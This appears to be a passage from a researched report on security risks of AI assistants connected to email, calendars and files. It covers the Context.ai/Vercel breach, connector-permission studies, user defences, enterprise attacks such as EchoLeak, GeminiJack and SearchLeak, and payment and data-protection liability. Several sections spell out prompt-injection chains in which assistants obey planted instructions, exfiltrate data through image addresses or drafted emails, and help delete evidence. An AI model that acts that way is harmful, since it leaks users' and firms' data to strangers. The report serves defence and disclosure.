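The 2026 case involved a consumer product. In June 2025, Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, whose AI agents could build presentations, documents and spreadsheets for individual users. Users could also let the agents act in their other accounts. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), another company's service handled those connections.

Trend Micro dates the start of the attack to about February 2026, when an infostealer called Lumma infected a computer at Context.ai. The security firm Hudson Rock traced the infection to an employee's machine, according to NHIMG, which offers training on software credentials. In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the consumer product.

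The intruder had already taken tokens, so closing the product did not solve the problem. Context.ai learned this only later, partly from Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. On 19 April, Context.ai announced that the intruder had probably compromised tokens belonging to some of its consumer users. The intruder appeared to have used one of them to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for the consumer product with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings had apparently permitted this. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into their Vercel account, and moved from there into the company's systems. The attacker could then read settings that customers had stored without marking them as sensitive, which can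 include passwords and keys for the customers' own databases.

Neither company explains how a token led to control of the whole Google account. A token normally allows only the requests within its scopes and does not sign its holder in. If the scopes covered mail, the attacker could have read a sign-in code or a reset link in the employee's inbox and used it elsewhere, which would also explain how the attacker got from Google to Vercel. This is a guess, but attackers in the earlier examples used access to a mailbox to get into other accounts in a similar way.

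Someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). Vercel says the attack affected a limited group of its customers and that a later search found a small number of additional accounts. It declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026.

Context.ai says the attacker probably compromised some consumer users' tokens, and Vercel believes the wider compromise may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. Vercel asked both administrators and individual owners of Google accounts to check whether they had ever connected the application. But Context.ai doesn't say how many of the tokens belonged to people using personal accounts, or whether the attacker read any of their mail. The only use of a stolen token that either company describes was against a firm.

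Users also had little chance to protect themselves. Context.ai discovered the intruder about a month before it made its announcement about the tokens. Someone who had tried the Office Suite once and forgotten it would have had no reason to look for it among their linked apps.

### Whether any consumer has lost anything

As of December 2026, none of these investigations and reports documents a confirmed case of a consumer losing money or private data after an attacker steered their assistant. Such losses may still have occurred.

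| Case | Known or intended victims | What the evidence confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Google's web search | Anyone whose assistant opens the page | Planted instructions, mostly crude |
| Barracuda's October emails | Firms, in the payment example | Emails with hidden instructions |
| Sneaky 2FA | Organisations in three industries | A working method of copying session cookies |
| Drift | Over 700 potentially affected organisations | Theft of company data, and email read in a few accounts |
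| Context.ai | Vercel, some of its customers, and some consumers | Theft from Vercel; consumers' tokens probably compromised |

None of the cases in the table confirms such a loss by a firm either. Addison (2026), writing for the security company Darktrace, warns that criminals may try to manipulate firms' AI systems with prompts hidden in everyday emails, but this warning does not show that any firm has been a victim.

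Consumer losses would be harder to discover. In the Drift case, the attacker deleted some traces of his searches, but the logs survived and professional investigators could read them. Households have no such logs. If a criminal obtained the woman's bank statement, she might blame a data breach at the bank, an infected laptop or a careless relative long before she suspected that the theft began with a question she had asked ChatGPT about her week.

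It is also possible that few criminals have bothered to plant instructions for AI assistants. Google notes that attackers consider whether an attack is worth the effort and expense, and that AI systems used to be unreliable at carrying out malicious actions even when an attacker had successfully planted instructions. A stolen cookie or token gives an attacker access without the need to manipulate the assistant. Google expects planted instructions to become more common and more sophisticated, because assistants can now do more and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

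The companies that run the assistants are best placed to determine whether these attacks have been used on real accounts. OpenAI's servers would have recorded the web request that ShadowLeak used to send out personal data, and Google can see when Gemini reads a stranger's invitation and then creates an event that the user did not ask for. The companies could search those records for the attacks that researchers have reported to them and publish how many they find on real accounts.

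## What users grant and what they understand

The number of people these attacks could affect depends on how many have connected an assistant to their accounts. Only the companies that run the assistants have exact numbers. Surveys give a rough estimate, but they record what people say they have connected, which may differ from what an assistant can access.

### How many people have connected an account

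Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed consumers for its 2026 report on consumer AI. According to TechRadar, 36% have given agents access to email, 33% to web browsers, 31% to messaging apps, 29% to cloud storage and 27% to calendars. Fewer have connected health apps (23%) or financial accounts (20%).

Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it benefits from high adoption figures. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) appeared under a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing, signed "From your partners at Menlo Ventures". The previous edition of the consumer report lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 beside its four human authors.

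TechRadar does not report how many people Menlo surveyed, or whether the percentages are shares of all adults, AI users or only agent users. The previous edition, *2025: The State of Consumer AI* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025), used Morning Consult's April 2025 survey of 5,031 US adults, weighted to represent the country. The 2026 survey may have used a different method.

The choice of group matters because estimates of how many people use agents vary widely. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which 8% of US adults used agentic AI. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey by SEON, a fraud prevention company, in which 68% of 2,026 US adults used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. The two surveys probably defined "agent" differently. If Menlo's 36% is a share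 of agent users, about 3% of US adults have connected their email based on the first survey, and about 24% based on the second.

People are more cautious about money. In SEON's survey, half of respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had requested. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt* reports that the share of respondents interested in letting AI manage their money directly fell from 20% in September to November 2025 to 16% in July to September 2026.

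Someone who denies an agent access to her bank but allows it into her mailbox has protected less than she may think, because many accounts send password reset links by email. Browser access can also include her bank account if she is signed in to it. A respondent in that position could truthfully tell Menlo that she had never connected a financial account.

### Connectors that change after approval

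A connector may also change after a user approves it. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 (37%) had changed. Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, covered the study under a headline saying that a third of connectors had changed their permissions. That overstates the finding, because PromptArmor counted any change, including a reworded tool description.

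A tool here is a single action that the assistant can call through a connector, such as searching files or sending a message. PromptArmor recorded which tools each connector offered, how it described them, what information they asked for, which OAuth scopes it requested and which internet address it used. Some of the changes clearly widened access:

- 21 connectors that could only read gained tools that create, edit or delete content.
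- 12 individual tools changed from read-only to able to write.
- Connectors requested 86 new scopes between them.
- Connectors already in use gained 1,686 new tools. OpenAI had flagged 196 of those on ChatGPT as destructive, meaning that they can delete or overwrite something.

The 21 connectors that went from reading to writing are less than 1% of the total. The new scopes were concentrated in a few products. Slack went from 1 scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox went from none to 8. If the total of 86 new scopes includes these, at most about 32 connectors, or 1.3%, requested new scopes. Dropbox's starting figure is odd because its connector already had three tools that could write, which should have required some permission. Part of the apparent growth may therefore come from more complete listings of existing scopes.

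PromptArmor does not report how many connectors gained at least one tool, so the share that widened access in any way is between 1% and 37%. For a person with files in Google Drive, new tools can matter more than a new scope. The Drive connector went from 35 tools to 47, and the new ones could delete, share and overwrite files.

The 37% may also understate the six-week rate. PromptArmor describes the 2,517 connectors as already live, but it counted only 1,442 connectors in the two catalogues in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. Many of the connectors it tracked were probably added partway through, so they had less time to change.

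PromptArmor reports that changes rarely came with a notification or a new request for consent, but it gives no count. A connector that needs a new OAuth scope normally has to send the user back to the consent screen, but a new tool that fits within an existing scope doesn't require this. For example, if a user has already approved `gmail.modify`, the company behind the connector can add a tool for sending mail without Google asking the user for consent again.

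Some changes affect how the assistant behaves but not what it can access. ChatGPT added a field for connectors to give the model standing instructions, and the number of connectors using it rose from almost none in early May to 283 by the end of June. Most use it to help the assistant work with their product. However, the Aleph connector's instructions were to send feedback whenever a tool gave a poor result, and PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain whatever sensitive data the user was working on.

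PromptArmor sells monitoring of such changes, but academic work shows a similar pattern. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 21,643 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. Half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised, two in five silently. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 published tools, in which the share of usage going to tools that change something outside the assistant rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

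Studies like these can show that the software changed, but not that anyone exploited the change or even that the tools behave as advertised. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed an MCP registry for 89 days and states this limit explicitly, since its data covered the published descriptions and not the live tools.

### What people see when they approve

Psychologists and security researchers were studying consent dialogs, browser warnings and Android permission screens long before people connected chatbots to their email. An assistant's use of its permissions is harder to predict. A torch app that asks for the camera will use it for much the same thing every day, but a user who gives ChatGPT access to Gmail cannot know which searches it will run next month or whose email will prompt them.

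*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) used interviews and a follow-up survey to study how software practitioners understand agents and decide what to allow. The practitioners often understood an agent mainly through what they could see it do. How closely they watched it depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, whether they had time, and how tired they were.

These people work with software, so ordinary consumers probably have an even vaguer understanding. Judging an agent by its visible behaviour works badly against the attacks in this field. In ShadowLeak, the user saw only a normal research report, and in the shared clipboard attack, a small label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail. The finding about tiredness gives some support to Miyamura's prediction that people will start approving prompts without thinking, but we can't estimate from it how soon that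 will happen or how many people will do it.

Users also aren't shown where their data goes. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to pass requests to a second AI service. Someone who asks Claude to find a meeting in Zoom may think she is sharing the request with two companies when a third is involved. Anthropic warns that connected services process data on their own systems under their own rules, according to Antipov, but users have to find that warning and then read each service's policy.

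Other researchers have asked people to make permission decisions in invented situations. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants imagined they were training a futuristic personal assistant and decided what data it could use for various requests. This kind of study can identify what influences these decisions, such as the type of data or the purpose. It is a poor guide to what people would click at home, partly because the researchers first asked participants about their privacy concerns, which may have made them more cautious.

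*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) came closer to real use by taking participants through a simulated day in which an assistant sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions for everyone. One group allowed or denied each action. A second group let the assistant take any action it judged to fit the request and answered questions only when the assistant was unsure. The third group set standing rules at the start, which the assistant then followed.

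Because the groups differed only in how they gave permission, a difference in how many harmful actions got through can be attributed to the permission system, which neither a survey nor an interview could establish. The absolute rates would apply less well to the woman at her kitchen table. Participants were told to answer carefully and to act as though they were "supervising a new assistant", and they had about 15 minutes with nothing else to do, whereas she sees a prompt while making dinner. But she would be protecting her own bank statement and they were protecting an invented one, which could bias the rates in the opposite direction.

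Careful reading may still not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a user can approve a series of actions that each look acceptable but together produce something she had forbidden. Suppose the woman lets ChatGPT copy figures from her bank statement into a household budget in her "Home" folder on Drive. A week later it asks to share that folder with a plumber who needs the floor plan. She agrees, and the plumber can now see the bank figures too.

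Someone would have to piece together entries in a complete log of the assistant's actions to find the mistake. The paper instead proposes a prompt that uses records of where the data came from to show what the pending action would do, given earlier actions. Here, the prompt would warn her that sharing the folder gives the plumber her bank figures. This is much better than just asking whether to share a folder, provided the software has tracked the figures correctly.

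### What one person can do

The usual security advice still applies: analysts who spoke to The National recommended unique passwords, a second sign-in factor and up-to-date software. These help against account takeover but not against an assistant that obeys a stranger's email. For assistants, Mohammed Aboul-Magd of the technology company SandboxAQ advised asking what the assistant "actually needs to do the job" and granting only that. His advice is expert opinion, not a measured result, so it is worth checking against the documented attacks.

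| Step | Would have stopped | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the mailbox | ShadowLeak, and the theft of Gmail data in ZombieAgent, CoSnitch and the shared clipboard attack | Reprompt, leaks of the conversation itself, and planted memories |
| Allowing reading only | Miyamura's emailed theft, Miggo's copied meetings, and deleted calendar events | ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent, CoSnitch, and false answers |
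| Removing unused apps | Later use of a token stolen from a forgotten app, and continued access by a fake calendar helper | Planted instructions read by an app the user keeps, and a thief inside the ChatGPT account |
| Holding back invitations from unknown senders | Calendar attacks by strangers | Invitations from known senders, emails, and phone notifications |

Disconnecting an account gives the most protection, because an assistant that cannot reach a mailbox cannot leak its contents, even if an attacker completely fools the model. It also leaves one fewer token for a thief to steal. Disconnecting only some accounts also helps. Miyamura's attack came in through the calendar and took data from email, so it would have failed against someone who had connected only one of them.

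An assistant with read-only access can still leak data. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* explains how ChatGPT could spell out a name by opening a series of the attacker's web addresses, one for each letter, which required only the ability to read mail and open pages. Read-only access does prevent the assistant from writing to the user's friends or deleting the evidence, so it is worth choosing where a product offers it. ChatGPT's Gmail connection has no read-only option. The closest substitute is the "Always ask" setting, which depends on the user reading the prompts.

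*Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) describes agents, already in use, that read all of a person's mail, draft some replies for approval and send others on their own. If the agents only drafted replies, the user would have a chance to catch a forged message before it was sent. But the agents may still have permission to send, so the protection depends on the software that makes them wait for approval.

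Reviewing the list of linked apps helps most with tools people tried once and forgot. In the Vercel case, according to Security Point Break's *The App You Forgot About Is Still Reading Your Email* (2026), the thief didn't have to guess a password and triggered no second-factor check, because the stolen token was legitimate. If the employee had removed the AI Office Suite before the thief used the token, the token should no longer have worked. A review is less useful for spotting the changes that PromptArmor measured. Google's page shows what an app may access, so an app that gains new tools within its old scopes will probably look the same as before. The assistant's own list of connectors and tools is a better place to check for those changes.

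Holding back calendar invitations has little downside. Google Calendar has two stricter settings: one adds invitations only from known senders, and the other adds them only after the user responds. The second protects her better because it also keeps out a former partner's invitation until she accepts it. The text may still reach her inbox in the invitation email, where an assistant with access to her mail could read it.

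If the woman who asks what is on this week disconnected Gmail, ChatGPT would leave the school trip out of its answer. She could instead connect Gmail for that one question and disconnect it afterwards. While Gmail was disconnected, no emailed instruction could set off an automatic task in her mailbox, and a thief who got into her ChatGPT account could not use it to search her mail. However, the parcel email would still be in her inbox the next time she connected Gmail.

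## How attacks on enterprise deployments differ

An enterprise deployment is an assistant that an organisation provides and administers for its staff, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini Enterprise. It shares a basic weakness with the assistants people set up for themselves, because its model also receives instructions and strangers' text in a single stream. The underlying models can also be the same. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Microsoft 365 Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4, which had also been available to the public in ChatGPT.

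The differences lie in what the assistant can reach, who supervises it, and who pays when something goes wrong.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, named the attack EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft. The attacker needed only an employee's email address. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, reports that more than 10,000 businesses were using Microsoft 365 Copilot by mid-2024.

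1. The attacker sends the employee an email that resembles normal business correspondence. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions does not flag it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and Teams chats, and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out the most sensitive information in front of it and writes that into the address of an image in its answer.
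4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but a Teams service on one of them would fetch any address it was given, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

Copilot could not send email by itself, but the attack did not require it to. The attacker also did not need to know what was in the firm's files, because the model selected what to steal. Aim Security wrote a long email covering many common office topics, from onboarding to leave, so that Copilot would be more likely to retrieve it.

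EchoLeak could leak anything in the model's context, which Ravia lists as the chat history, the material Copilot had fetched, and details loaded at the start, such as names. A single answer could therefore expose only what Copilot had gathered for that conversation, not every file the firm owned.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and said it knew of no use against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database scored it at 7.5. Like the risk ratings for the Gemini attacks, these scores don't measure how often anyone attempted the attacks.

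Aim Security's claim to be first applies only to attacks that need no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 flaw in the same product, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link that the employee still had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

Aim Security published two different answers to whether an administrator could have prevented EchoLeak. Ravia, who led the research, wrote that to the company's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented it. Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, instead attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration, and adds that organisations can label sensitive data or tell Copilot to ignore email from outside. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options to limit Copilot's use of outside communications, so the second answer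 may describe controls that arrived with the fix. Ignoring all outside email also makes the assistant less useful, because a sales team, for example, can't ask it what a customer wants.

### GeminiJack

GeminiJack, Noma Security's attack on Gemini Enterprise, worked similarly in Google's products. The attacker put instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee asked Gemini for something like the firm's budgets, it retrieved the attacker's text and followed it. Gemini gave the employee the requested information, but it also searched the connected Google services for terms such as "confidential" or "salary" and put the results in the address of an image, which the employee's browser loaded.

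Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate (*Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*). This is strong evidence that the attack path existed, but Noma's estimate of the damage is less convincing. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, reports that a single injection could take years of email and entire document collections. However, Gemini had to write the stolen text into an image address in its answer, and one answer has room for pages of text, not years of email.

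The larger danger is that the attack can run again for other people. An email to the woman's private address affects only her assistant, but a document that a whole firm can open may turn up in anyone's search. Suppose a firm has 500 employees, and each has a 2% chance in a given week of asking a question that retrieves the document. If their questions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

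1 − 0.98^500 ≈ 99.996%

For one person with a private mailbox and the same habits, the figure is 2%. These figures are invented, and the one for the company would be much lower if only a few employees could open the document.

News reports differ on when Noma reported the flaw to Google. SecurityWeek gives May 2025, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* gives June. The difference probably comes from the date "05/06/25", which Paganini repeats and which Americans read as May 6 and Europeans as 5 June. Google confirmed receipt in August and finished its fixes shortly before Noma published on 8 December. It changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval system and separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a developer product that had the same flaw.

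Business customers did not clearly get faster fixes than consumers. Among the enterprise cases, EchoLeak took about four months to fix and GeminiJack about six. Among the consumer cases, ShadowLeak took about seven weeks, ZombieAgent 81 days, Reprompt about five months and CoSnitch eight months. The comparison is rough because these are six different faults at three companies.

### The business version of Copilot

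Varonis did not explain why Reprompt, its one-click attack on Copilot Personal, did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. BeyondMachines credits the business product's extra controls: auditing through Microsoft Purview, data loss prevention rules, and restrictions set by administrators. The last two could have blocked the attack, but auditing only records what happened. BeyondMachines cites no test showing which control mattered, if any did.

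The distinction no longer held by 15 June 2026, when Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that began with the same kind of link. Varonis was surprised that the attack worked, because it expected a business product to have additional guardrails.

Copilot searched the victim's mail and put the result in the address of an image. Microsoft's software made such images harmless only after the answer was complete, but the browser requested the image while the text was still appearing. The request went to Bing, which Microsoft trusted, and Bing fetched the attacker's address.

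In the demonstration, the attacker received the title of one email, which contained a security code. Varonis says the attack could reach anything the user could open inside the organisation, including meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it.

Administrators at firms using Copilot Enterprise could not fix this flaw because it was in Microsoft's code. They could have searched their firms' logs for unusual links to Copilot, as Varonis now recommends, but they would have needed to know what to look for.

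### Barracuda's staged fraud

In August 2026, Barracuda presented a controlled attack in which its testers used Copilot after taking over an employee's email account. The testers typed requests directly, as the employee could have, and did not plant instructions for the model.

They first had Copilot create a rule that moved sign-in warnings to the Deleted Items folder. They then asked it who ran the company and had it draft an email to the chief executive in the employee's style. The chief executive clicked a link in the email, and a fake sign-in page of the kind described earlier captured the session.

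The testers used the chief executive's account to ask Copilot for a summary of recent financial email. Copilot found a $247,500 transfer awaiting final approval and drafted a message asking the finance team to change the recipient's bank details. A forwarding rule sent the team's replies to the testers and hid them from the chief executive. The finance team made the change and sent the payment to the testers' account. Copilot then helped the testers find and delete the evidence.

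Barracuda concludes that the assistant made the intruder faster but gave them no new privileges. The staged attack supports the claim about privileges, since every step relied on access that the stolen accounts already had, and criminals have long used inbox rules and fake payment requests by hand. But Barracuda did not time a second group of testers without Copilot, so it can't say how much faster the assistant made the work. It also doesn't explain whether the finance staff were free to refuse.

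A phone call to the chief executive would have stopped the payment. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, lists such independent checks of financial transactions and monitoring for suspicious inbox rules among the recommended defences. A firm can require two people to approve a large transfer, but at home the same person usually reads the bill and pays it.

### Whether consumers are worse protected

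The main argument that consumers are worse protected is that they lack the administrators and logs that firms have. The opposing argument is that a firm has much more to lose, because its assistant can search shared files as well as one person's mail.

Assistants in firms usually work with the permissions of the employee using them, so an attack through the assistant can reach only the files that employee can open. That could be most of the organisation's files for a chief executive or in a firm that shares documents loosely, but very few for a new receptionist in a firm that restricts sharing. Sharing can also give the attacker a way to collect the stolen data, as in Miggo's calendar attack, which depended on colleagues being able to see one another's events.

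Responsibility for losses also differs. In the United States, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, protects accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Business transfers mostly fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. A firm whose own staff send money to a thief normally has no right to a refund from its bank.

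| Question | Consumer assistant | Enterprise deployment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data can one compromise reach? | The user's, and what others have sent or shared with her | Everything the employee can open, including colleagues' and customers' data | SearchLeak, as Varonis describes it |
| Who approves connectors? | The user | The organisation, unless it leaves the choice to staff | Noma's account of GeminiJack; the Context.ai case |
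| Who keeps and reads logs? | The vendor keeps them; the user sees little beyond her chats | The vendor, and the organisation's security staff if they look | Purview auditing; the Drift investigation |
| Who can revoke access? | The user or the provider | The employee, an administrator or the provider | Google's account settings; the Drift case |
| What does an attacker gain? | Bank statements, reset links, a way to deceive friends | Also contracts, salaries and large pending payments | Barracuda's staged fraud |
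| Who bears a payment loss? | Often the bank, if the user did not authorise the payment | Often the firm, if its staff sent the money | Regulation E; Article 4A |

An administrator's approval offers limited protection. In Gemini Enterprise, the organisation chooses the data sources in advance, and the system then has "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries", as Noma told Infosecurity Magazine. Because one decision covers everyone, a careless choice exposes all staff, although a careful one protects those who would never have read a consent screen. Employees usually can't disconnect a source that the whole firm relies on, whereas an individual can disconnect Gmail when not using it.

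Formal certification also doesn't show whether a model will follow instructions in a stranger's document. AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise* lists many security and privacy standards for the product, including ISO 27001 and several SOC reports, but these assess how a company manages security.

Logs help more after an attack than during one. EchoLeak sent data out through a Microsoft service and SearchLeak through Bing, so a monitoring tool that looks for traffic to unknown websites would probably have missed both. Noma, which sells an alternative to the standard security tools, says those tools were not designed to detect such leaks.

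Once a firm suspects an attack, however, its staff can search the mail system for the malicious message, see who else received it, and block an application for every employee. The woman can only delete the email from her own inbox and disconnect the app from her own account, and she may never learn that she needs to.

How often firms suffer such attacks is nearly as unclear as it is for consumers. Addison (2026), in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email*, writes that prompt injection has so far had only a handful of attested victims. She names none, and both of her examples are attack techniques, not cases with victims. Her employer, Darktrace, has seen a 90% rise in the number of customer deployments with signs of possible attempts since it began monitoring in late 2025. The company gives no starting number and acknowledges that it can't always confirm what a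 given case was.

Consumers are therefore worse placed than firms to prevent, notice and investigate an attack, but a successful attack on a firm can do more damage, both to the firm and to the people whose records it holds. Nobody has published comparable figures on how often attacks are tried and how often they work in each setting, so it is unclear which of the two faces the greater overall risk. The law often protects individuals better than companies when a thief takes money without the account holder's authority.

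### A work inbox in a personal assistant

An employee who connects a work account to a personal assistant gives attackers a more valuable target than a personal account, with weaker supervision than an enterprise deployment. In the Context.ai case, a Vercel employee had signed up for a consumer product with a work account, and attackers used a stolen token to reach Vercel's systems.

ChatGPT lets users connect several Google accounts, which gives attackers another path to an employer's data. Suppose the woman connects her personal Gmail and her work account, and asks what is on this week in both. A stranger has sent the parcel email to her personal address, so it never passes through her employer's mail filter. If ChatGPT follows the planted instruction, it could search the work inbox and send out a customer's contract.

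The employer's log might record that ChatGPT read the contract, since the request used a token for the work account. The log would not contain the email that caused the request or the conversation with ChatGPT. The email is in the employee's private mailbox and the conversation is in her ChatGPT account, so investigators would need her cooperation to see either.

Her employer can block ChatGPT from the work account, which closes this path completely. But it can't turn on Lockdown Mode in her personal ChatGPT account, clear a planted memory there, or delete summaries of the contract from her old chats. When she leaves the job, closing the work account stops new searches but doesn't delete those summaries.

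Such a leak also raises legal problems. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, an employer normally decides how its customers' data is used and is responsible for it. When the employer buys an assistant for its staff, a contract requires the vendor to process that data on the employer's instructions, but when an employee uses a personal account, the vendor's agreement is with the employee. The employer may still have to report the breach, but it is unsettled how courts would divide responsibility between the employer, the employee and the vendor.

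### Recovering stolen money

A consumer's right to a refund depends on who made the payment. If a thief uses the consumer's assistant to obtain a reset link, takes over their bank or payment account, and transfers money himself, most payment laws treat the payment as unauthorised.

In the United States, Regulation E generally limits a consumer's loss to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her card or login, and to $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report a transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, she can lose whatever the thief takes after that deadline. EU law normally requires a refund by the end of the next business day and limits her share of the loss to €50. The UK limit is £35. She can lose these protections in the EU and the UK if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

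The result changes if the assistant deceives her into making the payment herself. A planted email might make ChatGPT tell her that the electricity company has a new account number. Regulation E generally does not cover payments she makes herself, even to a criminal. The EU's second Payment Services Directive did not give victims a general right to a refund in such cases either. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on new rules that would extend refunds to some victims of fraudsters who pose as their bank, but these rules would not obviously help with a false electricity bill.

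The UK is more generous. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of such scams for up to £85,000 when the money moves between UK accounts through the main bank transfer systems. The bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse to pay if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule also covers the smallest businesses and charities. The electricity bill fraud seems to fit the rule, but the rule was written for people who believe a criminal. It is unclear whether believing an assistant's summary without opening the email counts as gross negligence.

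Liability is least settled when the assistant makes a payment because of a planted instruction. For a transfer to count as unauthorised under Regulation E, someone other than the consumer must have started it without "actual authority". The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. A bank could argue that she gave her assistant that access. She could reply that software is not a person, or that she authorised it to pay her bills and not a stranger's. In the EU and the UK, the dispute would depend on whether she consented to the payment, and a correct login alone does not necessarily prove that she did.

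### Compensation for stolen data

Most losses from these attacks would be private information, not money. If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the GDPR requires the company responsible for the data to tell them. That company would normally be OpenAI for a personal ChatGPT account and the employer for an enterprise deployment, in which case the vendor must inform the employer of the breach. These duties apply to breaches, so a company that fixes a flaw and finds no sign that anyone used it generally doesn't have to notify anyone.

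The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation for damage, including distress. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a violation alone is not enough, but that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. The company must show that its security was appropriate. It is hard to predict how a court would apply that test to prompt injection. OpenAI could point out that nobody knows how to eliminate it, and the woman could answer that OpenAI knew this when it offered to connect her mailbox.

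Every US state requires companies to report some breaches, but most of these laws cover only listed kinds of information, such as a name together with a Social Security number. The theft of a summary of someone's medical correspondence might have to be reported in one state but not in another. California lets consumers sue for fixed damages, originally $100 to $750 per incident, when a business's poor security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted data. A consumer suing over an assistant would have to show that the law covered the stolen data and that the security was unreasonable.

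The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. An assistant's maker might therefore be liable if the assistant followed a stranger's instructions and deleted a user's family photographs. The maker would not be liable under the directive if the assistant sent the stranger the user's bank statement, because the directive does not treat a loss of privacy as damage in itself.

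To bring any of these claims, she would have to show how the data got out. If she is in the EU or the UK, she can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which might include a record of the searches the assistant ran in her mailbox. The company can take up to a month to reply, or longer if the request is complex, while an employer with audit logs could look up those searches the same day. She would also have to suspect the assistant before making the request.
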